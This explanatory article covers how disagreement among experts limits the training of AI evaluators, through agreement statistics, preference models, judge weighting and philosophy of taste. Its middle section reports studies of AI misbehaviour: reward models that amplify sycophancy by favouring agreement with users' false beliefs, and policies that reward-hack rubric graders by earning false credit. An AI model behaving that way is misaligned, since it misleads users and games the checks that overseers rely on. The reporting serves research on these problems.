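# Expert Disagreement as a Limit on Training AI Evaluators

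## What AI evaluators are and how they learn from experts

An AI evaluator is a model that judges work. It may score a research paper, grade a medical answer, rank short stories or sort scans into healthy and diseased. Developers use evaluators to compare other models and also to train them, since no panel of experts could read the hundreds of thousands of outputs that a training run produces. For much professional and creative work, the evaluator's standard of quality comes from people such as peer reviewers, physicians, editors and readers. Their recorded judgments supply the training signal, meaning the labels, preferences or rewards from which a model learns what to prefer.

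A label is a judgment about an item, used as the right answer in training. A preference pair is two items and a record of which one a judge preferred. A reward model learns from such pairs to score new items, while an LLM judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to grade or compare outputs. Both are evaluators, as are automated graders, AI reviewers and diagnostic classifiers.

### From an expert's verdict to a label

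Peer review leaves a large public record of reviewers' judgments, and Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) used part of it in *IdeaReward* to train a reward model for research ideas. They collected submissions to three machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML), along with the reviews and final decisions. A language model summarized each paper as a title, research question, motivations, methods and experiment plan. They then formed preference pairs by matching an accepted paper with a rejected one from the same conference and research area. For the test set, they kept only pairs whose average reviewer scores differed by at least half a point, to reduce noise from borderline cases. They trained on 19,670 pairs drawn from older reviews, citation counts and synthetic comparisons. The model picked the accepted idea in about 68% of the review-based test pairs, compared with 62.8% for the best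 of 23 existing evaluators and 50% for guessing.

Converting reviews into pairs loses a lot of information. Suppose three reviewers gave a paper 8, 8 and 3. If the conference accepted it, the pair records a win and omits the 3. The reviewers also judged a finished paper, while the model uses the label to learn about an idea. In a pilot check on 200 cases, people who judged the ideas directly made the same top choice as the paper-level record 84.5% of the time.

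Evaluators usually grade medical answers with a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical question, working from a reference answer that stood in for expert guidance. In one version of the method, each criterion has a weight: 1.0 if essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional, and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. An LLM judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. An answer that meets an essential and an optional criterion but misses an important one gets 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. No physician sees that answer. Expert judgment affects the score through what the criteria mention and how much each one counts, and this guidance improved results. Models trained on rubrics written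 with a reference answer scored 35.9% on HealthBench, a test of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, compared with 32.0% when the rubrics were written without one.

For short stories, there is seldom an expert verdict to start from. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) assembled about 100,000 pairs for *StoryAlign*, each with a premise, a chosen story and a rejected one. In roughly 6,000 pairs, the chosen story had more readers on the Chinese site Douban. Another 30,000 compare a human story with a language model's deliberately flawed rewrite, and 10,000 compare two machine-written continuations, one of which drew on the human original. A language model picked the winner in most of the rest. The trained evaluator found the preferred story among four candidates 75.0% of the time, against 66.3% for the best existing evaluator. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) used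 43,827 pairs of stories from Reddit and reached 78% on two-way choices, against 73% for the best untrained judge. These are real gains in predicting the labels, but a readership count also reflects a story's title, its author's following and the day it was posted, so it differs from a critic's opinion of the prose.

Labels also reflect the preferences of whoever gave them. *TIGER* (2026), a study of research ideas tailored to individual scientists, trained a separate evaluator, a reward model, on each researcher's ratings, and did the same with language models as the raters. The evaluator trained on ratings from one of these language models, Haiku, predicted Haiku's ratings 9 percentage points better than an evaluator trained on another model's ratings.

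### Where an error in the labels travels

Once developers have built an evaluator, they use it on other models. Both Xin and colleagues and Xia and colleagues used their evaluators to select the best of several candidate outputs. Gunjal and colleagues used their evaluator's scores to train a second model. The second model wrote 16 answers to each question, the evaluator scored them, and training made the kinds of answer that scored highly more likely. Over thousands of questions, this pushes the second model towards whatever the evaluator rewards, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

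Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, traced how one such mistake passes from the labels to the trained model. When a user states a false belief, one draft reply might agree and another correct it. If labellers lean towards the agreeable reply, the preference pairs record that lean, and the reward model fitted to them gives agreement a higher score. The model trained on those scores then learns to agree. To see how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers gave public reward models 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many such prompts. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the top score. Where the reward favoured agreement, the chosen reply endorsed the user's error more often as the number of replies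 grew; on the other prompts, it did so less often. The error starts in the labels, and the later stages enlarge it even though every component works as designed.

Graders can also make errors when applying a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a weak grader and had three stronger models re-check each criterion on which the trained model had newly earned credit. All three rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% by the end. Many of the false credits went to answers that met half of a two-part criterion, or that stayed on topic without making the required claim. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The checkers were language models, but their agreement with human graders was within the range found between human graders. Even with the stronger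 grader, judges who saw no rubric preferred the model from before training, because the rubric rewarded completeness and the answers had grown longer and less accurate. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model can learn to score well with a judge without writing good answers.

### Tasks that a program can check

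Training on mathematical proofs or code is different because a program can check the result. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, and a unit test runs the code and compares its output with the expected one. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this is formally a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call such tasks crisp, meaning that success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria of success, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule. The troublesome cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is also systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues find many of these when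 they consider handing AI safety research to AI.

Crisp tasks can also go wrong, since a programmer can write a bad test. Shapira and colleagues distinguish this kind of error from a reward model's by what the mistake means. If a unit test rewards broken code, someone specified the test wrongly and can repair it. But a reward model that favours flattery because its labellers did has reproduced its data faithfully, so debugging will find no discrepancy between the model and the data.

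Labels for fuzzy tasks have three limits. First, experts disagree. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians who ranked the same AI outputs agreed only moderately, with median correlations between 0.38 and 0.57, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Second, institutions apply different standards, so an acceptance at one conference can't be compared directly with a rejection at another. Xin and colleagues therefore paired papers only within the same conference. Third, outcomes arrive late. A reviewer decides on a paper within months, but the citations that might show its worth build up over years.

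### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent judgments of the same item agree. Validity is the degree to which a judgment tracks the quality or fact it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too heavy is reliable but invalid. A single judgment can hardly be valid without being reliable, because a verdict that changes at random between readings cannot closely track what it is meant to measure.

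*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the two properties separately in seven LLM judges by editing scientific claims in two ways. Some edits changed only the wording, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others made the claim overreach its evidence, for instance by dropping a hedge or widening the population, and human annotators confirmed that these edits changed the correct verdict. At a matched setting, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the wording edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that changed the correct verdict. All seven would have passed a test of consistency alone. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found a cruder version of this problem among 21 LLM judges. Two of them gave almost the same verdicts each time they saw the same items, with a reliability above 0.95, but were markedly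 biased by an answer's position on the page. The more biased of the two departed from an even split between positions by 19 percentage points.

Checking validity requires some standard outside the judgments themselves. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) note in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that studies of image quality often have no such standard and so measure reliability instead. Much work on AI evaluators does the same, commonly using "accuracy" to mean agreement with labels. The choice of labels then matters a great deal. In the comparison by Xin and colleagues, SciJudge picked the more cited of two ideas 60.6% of the time, the highest figure among the existing evaluators. On pairs decided by peer reviewers, it scored 51.6%, barely better than chance.

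### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It flatters judges whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. Take two doctors who each examine the same 100 patients and each call 90 of them healthy:

| | Doctor B: healthy | Doctor B: ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A: healthy** | 83 | 7 | 90 |
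| **Doctor A: ill** | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 83 + 3 = 86 patients, an agreement rate of 86%. Now suppose that each doctor had handed out the same number of verdicts at random. Both would say "healthy" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of patients and both would say "ill" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance alone yields 82%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

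κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Kappa is low here because the two doctors agreed on only three of the 17 patients that at least one of them called ill. An evaluator would learn fairly similar ideas of "healthy" from either doctor, but very different ideas of illness.

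One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common each verdict is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two veterinary examiners who graded the left eyes of 60 dogs as fit or unfit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 88% of the dogs, but they would have agreed on 86% by chance, so kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that the two verdicts were about equally common, with the examiners still disagreeing on seven dogs, kappa rose to 0.77. A low kappa for a rare disease may therefore reflect the rarity as much as the doctors, and comparing kappas across studies means little unless the mix of cases is similar. It is sensible to report both kappa and the percentage agreement. Norman and colleagues found that an LLM judge that matches human verdicts 85%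 of the time on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons, has a kappa of about 0.48.

A high overall kappa can hide much lower agreement on some kinds of criteria. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared an automated grader with three physicians who applied the same rubrics. The grader's kappa against the physicians' majority vote was 0.861, while the physicians averaged 0.810 when each was compared with a reference built from the other two. On criteria that tested whether an answer had applied the medical evidence correctly to the patient, individual physicians reached only 0.48 to 0.69. The grader reached 0.697, but Zhao and colleagues decline to call that an advantage because the physicians' verdicts were ambiguous.

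For numerical scores, such as a reviewer's mark out of ten, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. The standard model, set out in *Bias-corrected estimator for intraclass correlation coefficient*, treats each score as an overall average, plus an amount that belongs to the item, plus a deviation that varies from one rating to the next. The ICC is the share of the total variation that comes from the items:

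ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance within items)

If papers differ from one another with a variance of 1, and the scores that different reviewers give the same paper differ with a variance of 2, the ICC is 1/3. The other two thirds of the variation in scores reflects who reviewed the paper, along with any inconsistency in the reviewers. Averaging three independent reviews reduces the within-paper variance to 2/3 and raises the ICC to 0.6. Because both figures describe the same reviewers, Geijer and colleagues insist that a study state which version of the ICC it reports. They also separate consistency from absolute agreement. A reviewer who marks every paper two points lower than a colleague still ranks the papers identically. The lower marks do no harm to a preference pair drawn from that reviewer's own scores, but they can determine whether a paper passes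 an editor's fixed cut-off.

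## How much a model can recover from labels that disagree

The ICC separates the variation between items from everything else. To see what a model could learn from reviewers who disagree, it helps to divide up "everything else" too. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, did this for the 2014 NeurIPS conference, whose program they had chaired. They treat each reviewer's score as the overall average plus three parts:

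score = average + shared quality + leniency + own opinion

Shared quality is the part of a score that is the same for all of a paper's reviewers, and leniency is the part that is the same for every paper a reviewer marks. Own opinion is the remainder, which reflects the reviewer's particular view of that paper. Suppose the average score is 5. A paper that reviewers generally like might gain 1.5 points, a harsh reviewer might take off 0.5, and that reviewer's distaste for the topic might take off another 2, leaving a score of 4.

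Each reviewer marked several papers and each paper had several reviewers, so Cortes and Lawrence could split the variance of about 6,000 scores into three parts: 1.28 for the paper's shared quality, 0.24 for the reviewer's leniency and 1.27 for the reviewer's own opinion. A model that sees only the paper can predict at most the shared quality, which accounts for 46% of the variation in raw scores. If the developer also supplies the reviewer's identity, the model can learn how lenient each reviewer is, which raises the limit to 54%. To go further, it would have to learn each reviewer's tastes, but most reviewers marked only four papers.

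In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein name these differences and define noise as unwanted variability in professional judgments. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives an example of each kind. Level noise, which is the leniency term, is a difference in judges' averages, as when one court sentences bank robbers more harshly than another. Pattern noise is a judge's own response to particular cases, as when underwriters price the same policy differently. Occasion noise is a difference within one judge, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days. The 1.27 for own opinion mixes pattern noise with occasion noise because no reviewer scored a paper twice from scratch. A model with enough labels from one reviewer could learn that reviewer's lasting tastes, but it could never learn occasion noise, such as the effects of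 a bad day.

In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Kahneman defines bias as the average error and noise as the variability of the errors. The mean squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. Kahneman and his co-authors restrict this equation to judgments that have a true value, since without one there is no error to measure. It therefore fits a diagnosis better than a book review.

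### What averaging removes

Leniency is fairly easy to deal with, because a conference can estimate each reviewer's offset and subtract it. Reviewers' own opinions are harder to remove, but if they are independent, they partly cancel in an average. With k reviewers, the variance of the averaged opinion falls to 1.27/k, so the reliability of the average score is:

reliability = 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/k)

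This gives about 0.50 for one reviewer, 0.75 for three and 0.91 for ten. Each figure is also the expected correlation between the averages of two independent panels of that size.

Two separate committees reviewed 166 of the 2014 conference's papers, which allowed a check of the formula. Each paper had at least three reviewers per committee, so the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.75 between the committees' average scores. The actual correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence call this consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.502, the predicted correlation between two individual reviewers. The result is about three standard errors below 0.75, the prediction that accounts for averaging.

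Errors shared within a committee could explain the shortfall. Reviewers discussed each paper, so a confident mistake by one of them could have spread to the rest. About nine in ten papers went to only one committee, and for those papers the model can't separate a committee's shared error from the paper's quality, so it would count both in the 1.28. If about 0.34 of the 1.28 were shared error, the expected correlation would drop from 0.75 to 0.55. The scores can't confirm this explanation. The correlation between the committees fell as late reviews came in and then recovered during the discussion period, so discussion may also have moved both committees towards the papers' actual quality, though the estimates over time were very uncertain. Whatever the cause, a developer who averages three reviews from one panel should expect a less reliable label than the formula predicts.

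Averaging reviewers' scores does not remove an error that all the reviewers share. Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part of the score "objective quality", but their model establishes only that reviewers share it. They point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. As a milder example, suppose that 0.40 of the 1.28 in shared variance reflects a fashion for certain topics that is unrelated to merit. Merit then accounts for the other 0.88, and even the average score from unlimited reviewers correlates with merit at only √(0.88/1.28) ≈ 0.83.

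| Reviewers | Reliability of the average | Correlation with shared quality | Correlation with merit, if 0.40 is fashion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

If reviewers share a fashion, nobody can detect it from their scores alone, however many scores there are, and an evaluator trained on those scores would apply it to every paper. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if a review process is going to make errors, it may be better for the errors to vary, so that no type of paper is always rejected. Replacing many reviewers with one model removes that protection.

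Panels of LLM judges have the same problem, since they often share a preference for long answers or a certain style. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats the judges' scores as a mixture of quality and such shared influences, and uses correlations among the judges to separate them. This reduced the error of the combined scores by up to 26.8% on 12 public benchmarks. However, the correlations don't show which factor is quality. By default, the method picks the factor that explains the most shared variation, which is the wrong choice wherever a shared preference affects the scores more than quality does. Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items in doubtful cases. This works for a bias peculiar to language models, but not for one that the human raters share.

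### Why human agreement is not the ceiling

Researchers have often assumed that a model can't agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) took this as its main hypothesis, in the form that agreement between annotators is roughly the upper bound on a classifier's performance. The assumption fails in a simple case. Suppose two experts make a series of two-way choices and agree on 71% of them, a realistic rate for expert labels. Suppose also that each is right with the same probability p and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

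p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

If the experts do better than chance, p = (1 + √0.42)/2 ≈ 0.82. A perfect evaluator would therefore match each expert about 82% of the time, 11 percentage points more often than the experts match each other. It would match the majority vote of three such experts about 92% of the time.

Errors in an expert's labels can make an evaluator look less accurate than it is. An evaluator that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the expert's, would match the expert's labels only about 76% of the time. Anyone who took the labels as truth would put its error rate at 24% instead of 10%. An evaluator that matches an expert 71% of the time can still improve, because under these assumptions it is only about as accurate as one expert.

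Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove an upper bound on experts' average accuracy. The bound assumes that an expert is at least as likely to be right when another expert is right as when the other is wrong, but it doesn't require equal error rates or independence. For a large panel, the bound is roughly the square root of the experts' average agreement rate, so experts who agree 71% of the time can have an average accuracy of at most about 84%. Their accuracy could be much lower, because experts can share a mistake.

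Xu and colleagues also prove that a model's true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with human labels, provided that when the human label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. Using these bounds, they conclude that several language models were very probably better than the average annotator at classifying sentiment and at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The condition is hard to meet for an evaluator trained on the same experts' labels, because the evaluator has probably learned any mistakes those experts share.

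A model can become more consistent than the annotators who labelled its training data. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two noisy annotators who each labelled half of 1,000 training items. On test items that both annotators labelled, their kappa with each other was 0.16, while the trained model's kappa with them was about 0.35. Each training item had just one label, so the model could not average over annotators. Instead, it averaged over similar items and then always gave the more likely answer, while the annotators sometimes gave the less likely one. The model usually kept its advantage when the annotators had different thresholds for saying yes, but lost it when they relied heavily on information that the model didn't have.

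When experts apply different standards, the ceiling on an evaluator's agreement with a randomly chosen expert can be as low as the experts' rate of agreement with each other. Suppose each expert in a large pool follows a fixed standard, and the pool is unanimous on 42% of the items and evenly divided on the other 58%. Two experts picked at random agree on all of the unanimous items and half of the others, or 71% of all items. An evaluator can do no better, because any verdict on a divided item matches only half of the pool. For a large pool, an agreement rate of 71% is compatible with any ceiling between 71% and 82%. The exact ceiling depends on how the disagreement is spread across items.

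### What a preference pair leaves out

Most reward models learn from preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a score r and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of 0 between the scores of A and B means even odds, and a gap of 2.2 means that experts prefer A 90% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If 70 of 100 experts preferred A, the best-fitting gap for that pair is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

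The log-odds gap between A and B is 0.85 whether every expert chooses A seven times in ten, or 70 experts always choose A and 30 always choose B. A developer can reasonably treat the votes for B as noise in the first case, but in the second, an evaluator that favours A will contradict the same 30 people every time the question comes up.

Developers who take a majority vote before training discard information about how divided the judges were. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref, a set of chatbot comparisons with four human judges per pair. With majority labels, the model gave the reply it scored higher an average win probability of 0.79 where the judges agreed and 0.80 where they were divided. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 0.67 and 0.66, so the model became less confident on both groups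 but no better at distinguishing them. The test pairs were new to the model, so to do better it would have had to predict from the text alone which replies divide people, and a single score per reply is a poor way to express that division.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous choices between two options show how judges split overall but not why, no matter how many choices a developer collects. An even split could come from judges who waver, from two fixed camps, or from judges who see no difference and pick at random because the form doesn't allow ties.

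Asking the same judges twice separates wavering from fixed camps. In the 70/30 example, two different judges disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time under either explanation. A wavering judge also gives two different answers 42% of the time, but a member of a fixed camp never does. Saravanan and colleagues show that the disagreement rate between judges minus the rate within a judge measures the lasting part of the disagreement. If different judges disagree 42% of the time and the same judge changes their answer 20% of the time, the lasting part is 22 points, or about half. To find out how many judges have no preference, the form must also offer that answer.

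The proof treats a judge's two answers as separate draws. A judge who remembers the first answer and repeats it will seem more consistent than they are, so the second asking should come after a delay, or among enough other items to make the first answer hard to recall. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data, but there is evidence that lasting differences between judges are common. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, annotators agreed with themselves more than with each other in every dataset except one, which contained many low-quality labels.

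Knowing which judge gave each label helps even when no judge labels the same pair twice. If one critic chose the more experimental story in nine of ten different pairs, those choices are unlikely to be the result of wavering. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) derives a partial correction for training that needs only two comparisons from each person. Many public datasets don't show which comparisons came from the same person, because they release a single combined label for each pair.

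Making raters pick one answer can also distort the test of an evaluator. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish between real differences of interpretation, lapses of attention, and the effect of having to pick one answer when several seem reasonable. They compared five commercial language models as judges of whether a text was toxic. The judge chosen by the usual method, agreement with a single "gold" label per item, performed 34% worse than the judge chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

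### Weighting the judges

If some judges are better than others, a developer can do better than counting their votes equally. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method in 1979. It assumes that each item has one true label and that each judge's probability of giving any particular label depends only on the item's true label. A table of these probabilities, called a confusion matrix, can show, for example, that a doctor rarely misses a disease but often diagnoses it in patients who don't have it.

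Nobody knows the true labels at the start, so the method estimates them and the judges' error rates in turn:

1. Take a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote.
2. Estimate each judge's confusion matrix by comparing that judge's labels with the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to judges who now look reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

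Suppose the method has found that one doctor is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The better doctor calls a scan diseased and the other two call it healthy. A majority vote would label the scan healthy. But if disease and health were equally likely beforehand, the better doctor's verdict makes the odds of disease 9 to 1, and each of the other two verdicts divides those odds by 1.5, which leaves 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of disease.

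This method can work well when the question has a correct answer. *BayesPath* (2026) applied an adapted version to an AI system that identified tissue in microscope slides. Without any correct labels to learn from, the method identified the system's main mistakes, such as labelling heart as muscle. *VGGSounder* (2025), which labelled sounds and images in videos, also used a trusted set of answers to anchor the estimates.

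The weights depend on two assumptions. As *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes, the method assumes that judges err independently once the true label is fixed. If several judges share a mistake, they appear to confirm one another and all gain weight. The method also assumes that there is a true label. If seven critics value plot and three value style, the three will usually differ from the majority on stories where these standards conflict. The method will then class them as unreliable, just as it would critics who judge badly. If they differ from the majority more than half the time, their votes for a story will count as evidence against it.

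The method is also harder to apply to scores, because it sorts items into separate classes. *AGORA* (2026) points out that this is the wrong model when quality varies continuously, as a paper's merit presumably does.

### What happens when hidden differences are ignored

Developers usually pool the preference pairs and fit one score per item, without modeling the judges. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied these scores when judges differ in ways the data don't record. They proved that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks items by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each item by its average chance of beating the others.

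The Borda count ignores how much a judge cares, which can make it favour items that nobody loves. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups of readers who compare summaries. The numbers show how much each group values each length:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **Group B** | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Group C** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

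The medium summary has the lowest average value. But if each reader chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, it beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, so the trained model ranks it first. Models trained this way therefore underrate work that divides its readers. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, some items were worth a great deal to half of the judges and nothing to the rest. These items had the highest average value, but the learned scores followed the Borda count, which places them near the middle.

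The ranking also depends on which items were compared. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third answer's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% is enough to reverse the order of the top two answers, even with unlimited data.

The Borda count is arguably a fair way to combine opinions, and averaging can let a few judges with extreme views dominate the result. But developers who fit a Bradley-Terry model get the Borda count without having chosen it. They can't count on reprocessing the same data to get the average instead, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, even an unlimited number of them. They also show that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if the judges' differences follow the same random pattern for every item. The two rankings may differ when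 disagreement is concentrated on particular kinds of work.

Labels can disagree because raters were asked different questions, not only because the raters themselves differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters chose the more helpful reply in half of the pairs and the less harmful reply in the other half. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of these prompts, and the one trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred it for 52.4%. A model trained on both halves, with no record of which question the raters had answered, preferred it for 25.1%.

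## Whether a disputed judgment has a right answer

Dawid and Skene's assumption that each item has one true label is safe for judging a slide of heart tissue, but much less safe for judging a short story or a piece of advice. Philosophers have long argued about whether judgments of the second kind have right answers. If they do, an expert who disagrees with a correct label is wrong, but if they don't, the label may only reflect which experts the developer asked.

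### One dispute in three parts

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot that they have hardly slept since their partner left and can't see the point of anything. One draft reply tells them to call a crisis line tonight and see a doctor tomorrow. The other asks what their nights are like and what sort of help they want. Two psychiatrists compare the drafts. Dr Adams prefers the directive reply, and Dr Brown prefers the open one. Psychiatrists often disagree about such replies.

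Experts may disagree about a fact (whether this person is in immediate danger of suicide), a prediction (which reply makes the person more likely to get help), or values (such as how much it matters to leave the decision to the person).

Suppose they agree about the danger and both count getting help as worth 100 points. Each doctor multiplies this by the extra chance of getting help that they expect from the directive reply, then subtracts a cost for telling a distressed adult what to do:

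| | Extra chance of getting help | Cost of directing the person | Net value of the directive reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dr Adams** | 20% | 10 | +10 |
| **Dr Brown, if they differ in forecast** | 5% | 10 | −5 |
| **Dr Brown, if they differ in values** | 20% | 25 | −5 |

Dr Brown prefers the open reply in both versions, so the preference pair is the same. A trial showing that directive replies add 20 percentage points would change Dr Brown's preference if the doctors differ only in their forecasts, but not if they differ in their values. To find out which dispute the label reflects, a developer has to ask for the forecast and the preference separately.

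### A standard set by good critics

David Hume argues in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that even taste has a standard. He qualifies the view that a thousand readers may have a thousand different feelings about a poem without any of them being wrong, since a feeling of pleasure refers to nothing beyond itself and so can't be false. Hume replies that tastes seem equal to us only when the works are close in quality. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would not be taken seriously.

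Hume thought that some qualities in a work are naturally fitted to please, but that many people fail to notice them. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and a key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom. A majority vote of those present would have produced the wrong label. The kinsmen also disagreed with each other, although each was right about what he had tasted. Two reviewers who find different flaws in a paper may likewise both be right.

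Hume's standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of critics with sound sense, delicate perception, practice, broad experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He admits that such critics are rare and hard to identify, but insists that whether someone has these qualities is a question of fact. He thinks the best test of delicacy is how a person responds to works that many nations and ages have admired. Treating citations as a scientific community's verdict relies on similar evidence. Hume's test is weakest for new kinds of work, because a critic who qualifies by admiring Homer and Virgil may still be a poor judge of the first novel in a new style.

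Hume also concedes that good critics would still disagree for two reasons, personal temperament and the customs of their era and country. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Hume calls such preferences innocent and says no standard can decide between them, though a critic who condemns every style but one is still wrong.

Hume would first look for defects in the two psychiatrists. Dr Brown may never have worked with people in crisis, or Dr Adams may be overreacting to a recent lawsuit. If only one doctor has such a defect, the other's verdict is the better label. If neither does and they differ only in temperament, with one preferring plain speech and the other gentleness, the label depends on which of them the developer asked. Hume might not excuse a difference over how far a doctor may override a patient's choice, because that is a moral question, and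 he treats a poem's approval of vice as a real fault, whatever the customs of the poet's time.

### Disagreement without a mistake

Kölbel (2004), in *Faultless Disagreement*, defends the more permissive view that disagreements can be faultless, meaning that one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso and Felicity thinks he isn't, though both know the paintings well and have thought hard about them.

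A short proof seems to rule this out:

1. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue.
2. If he isn't, Olivia believes something untrue.
3. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
4. So one of them has made a mistake.

A realist accepts the proof and holds that one of the two is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. Kölbel objects that this doesn't explain why people who disagree about how many others are in the room assume that someone has made a mistake, while people who disagree about whether sardines are tasty don't.

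One way to avoid the conclusion is to say that "Matisse is better" just means "I prefer Matisse". Olivia and Felicity can then both be right, but they no longer contradict each other, since each is describing only her own preference. Kölbel rejects this account with an example about changing one's mind. On Monday someone believes that Matisse is better and that they prefer him. By Wednesday, after looking at the paintings again, they think the first belief was false. The second was still true, because they did prefer Matisse on Monday. If the two beliefs had the same content, one couldn't be false while the other was true.

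Kölbel's own solution makes truth relative to a perspective and changes the third step, so that a mistake means believing something untrue from one's own perspective. He compares this to tense. "It is raining" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday without a change of meaning. Similarly, the claim that Matisse is better can be true from Olivia's perspective and false from Felicity's, and Olivia still affirms exactly what Felicity denies.

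Critics reply that this preserves the form of a contradiction but not its function. Learning that someone disagrees normally gives a person some reason to think again. *Disagreement Relativism and Doxastic Revision* argues that faultless disagreements never rationally require either side to revise its belief, so they lack a role that disagreements characteristically have. Kölbel agrees with the philosopher Huw Price that people argue, and so pool what they know, because they assume that one side must be wrong. He would keep that assumption for most questions but drop it where the right belief depends on the believer's own constitution, as with food. Baker, in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, doubts that relativists can explain where those limits fall in aesthetics. Hume's comparison of Ogilby with Milton shows why the limits matter, because few people would call that disagreement faultless.

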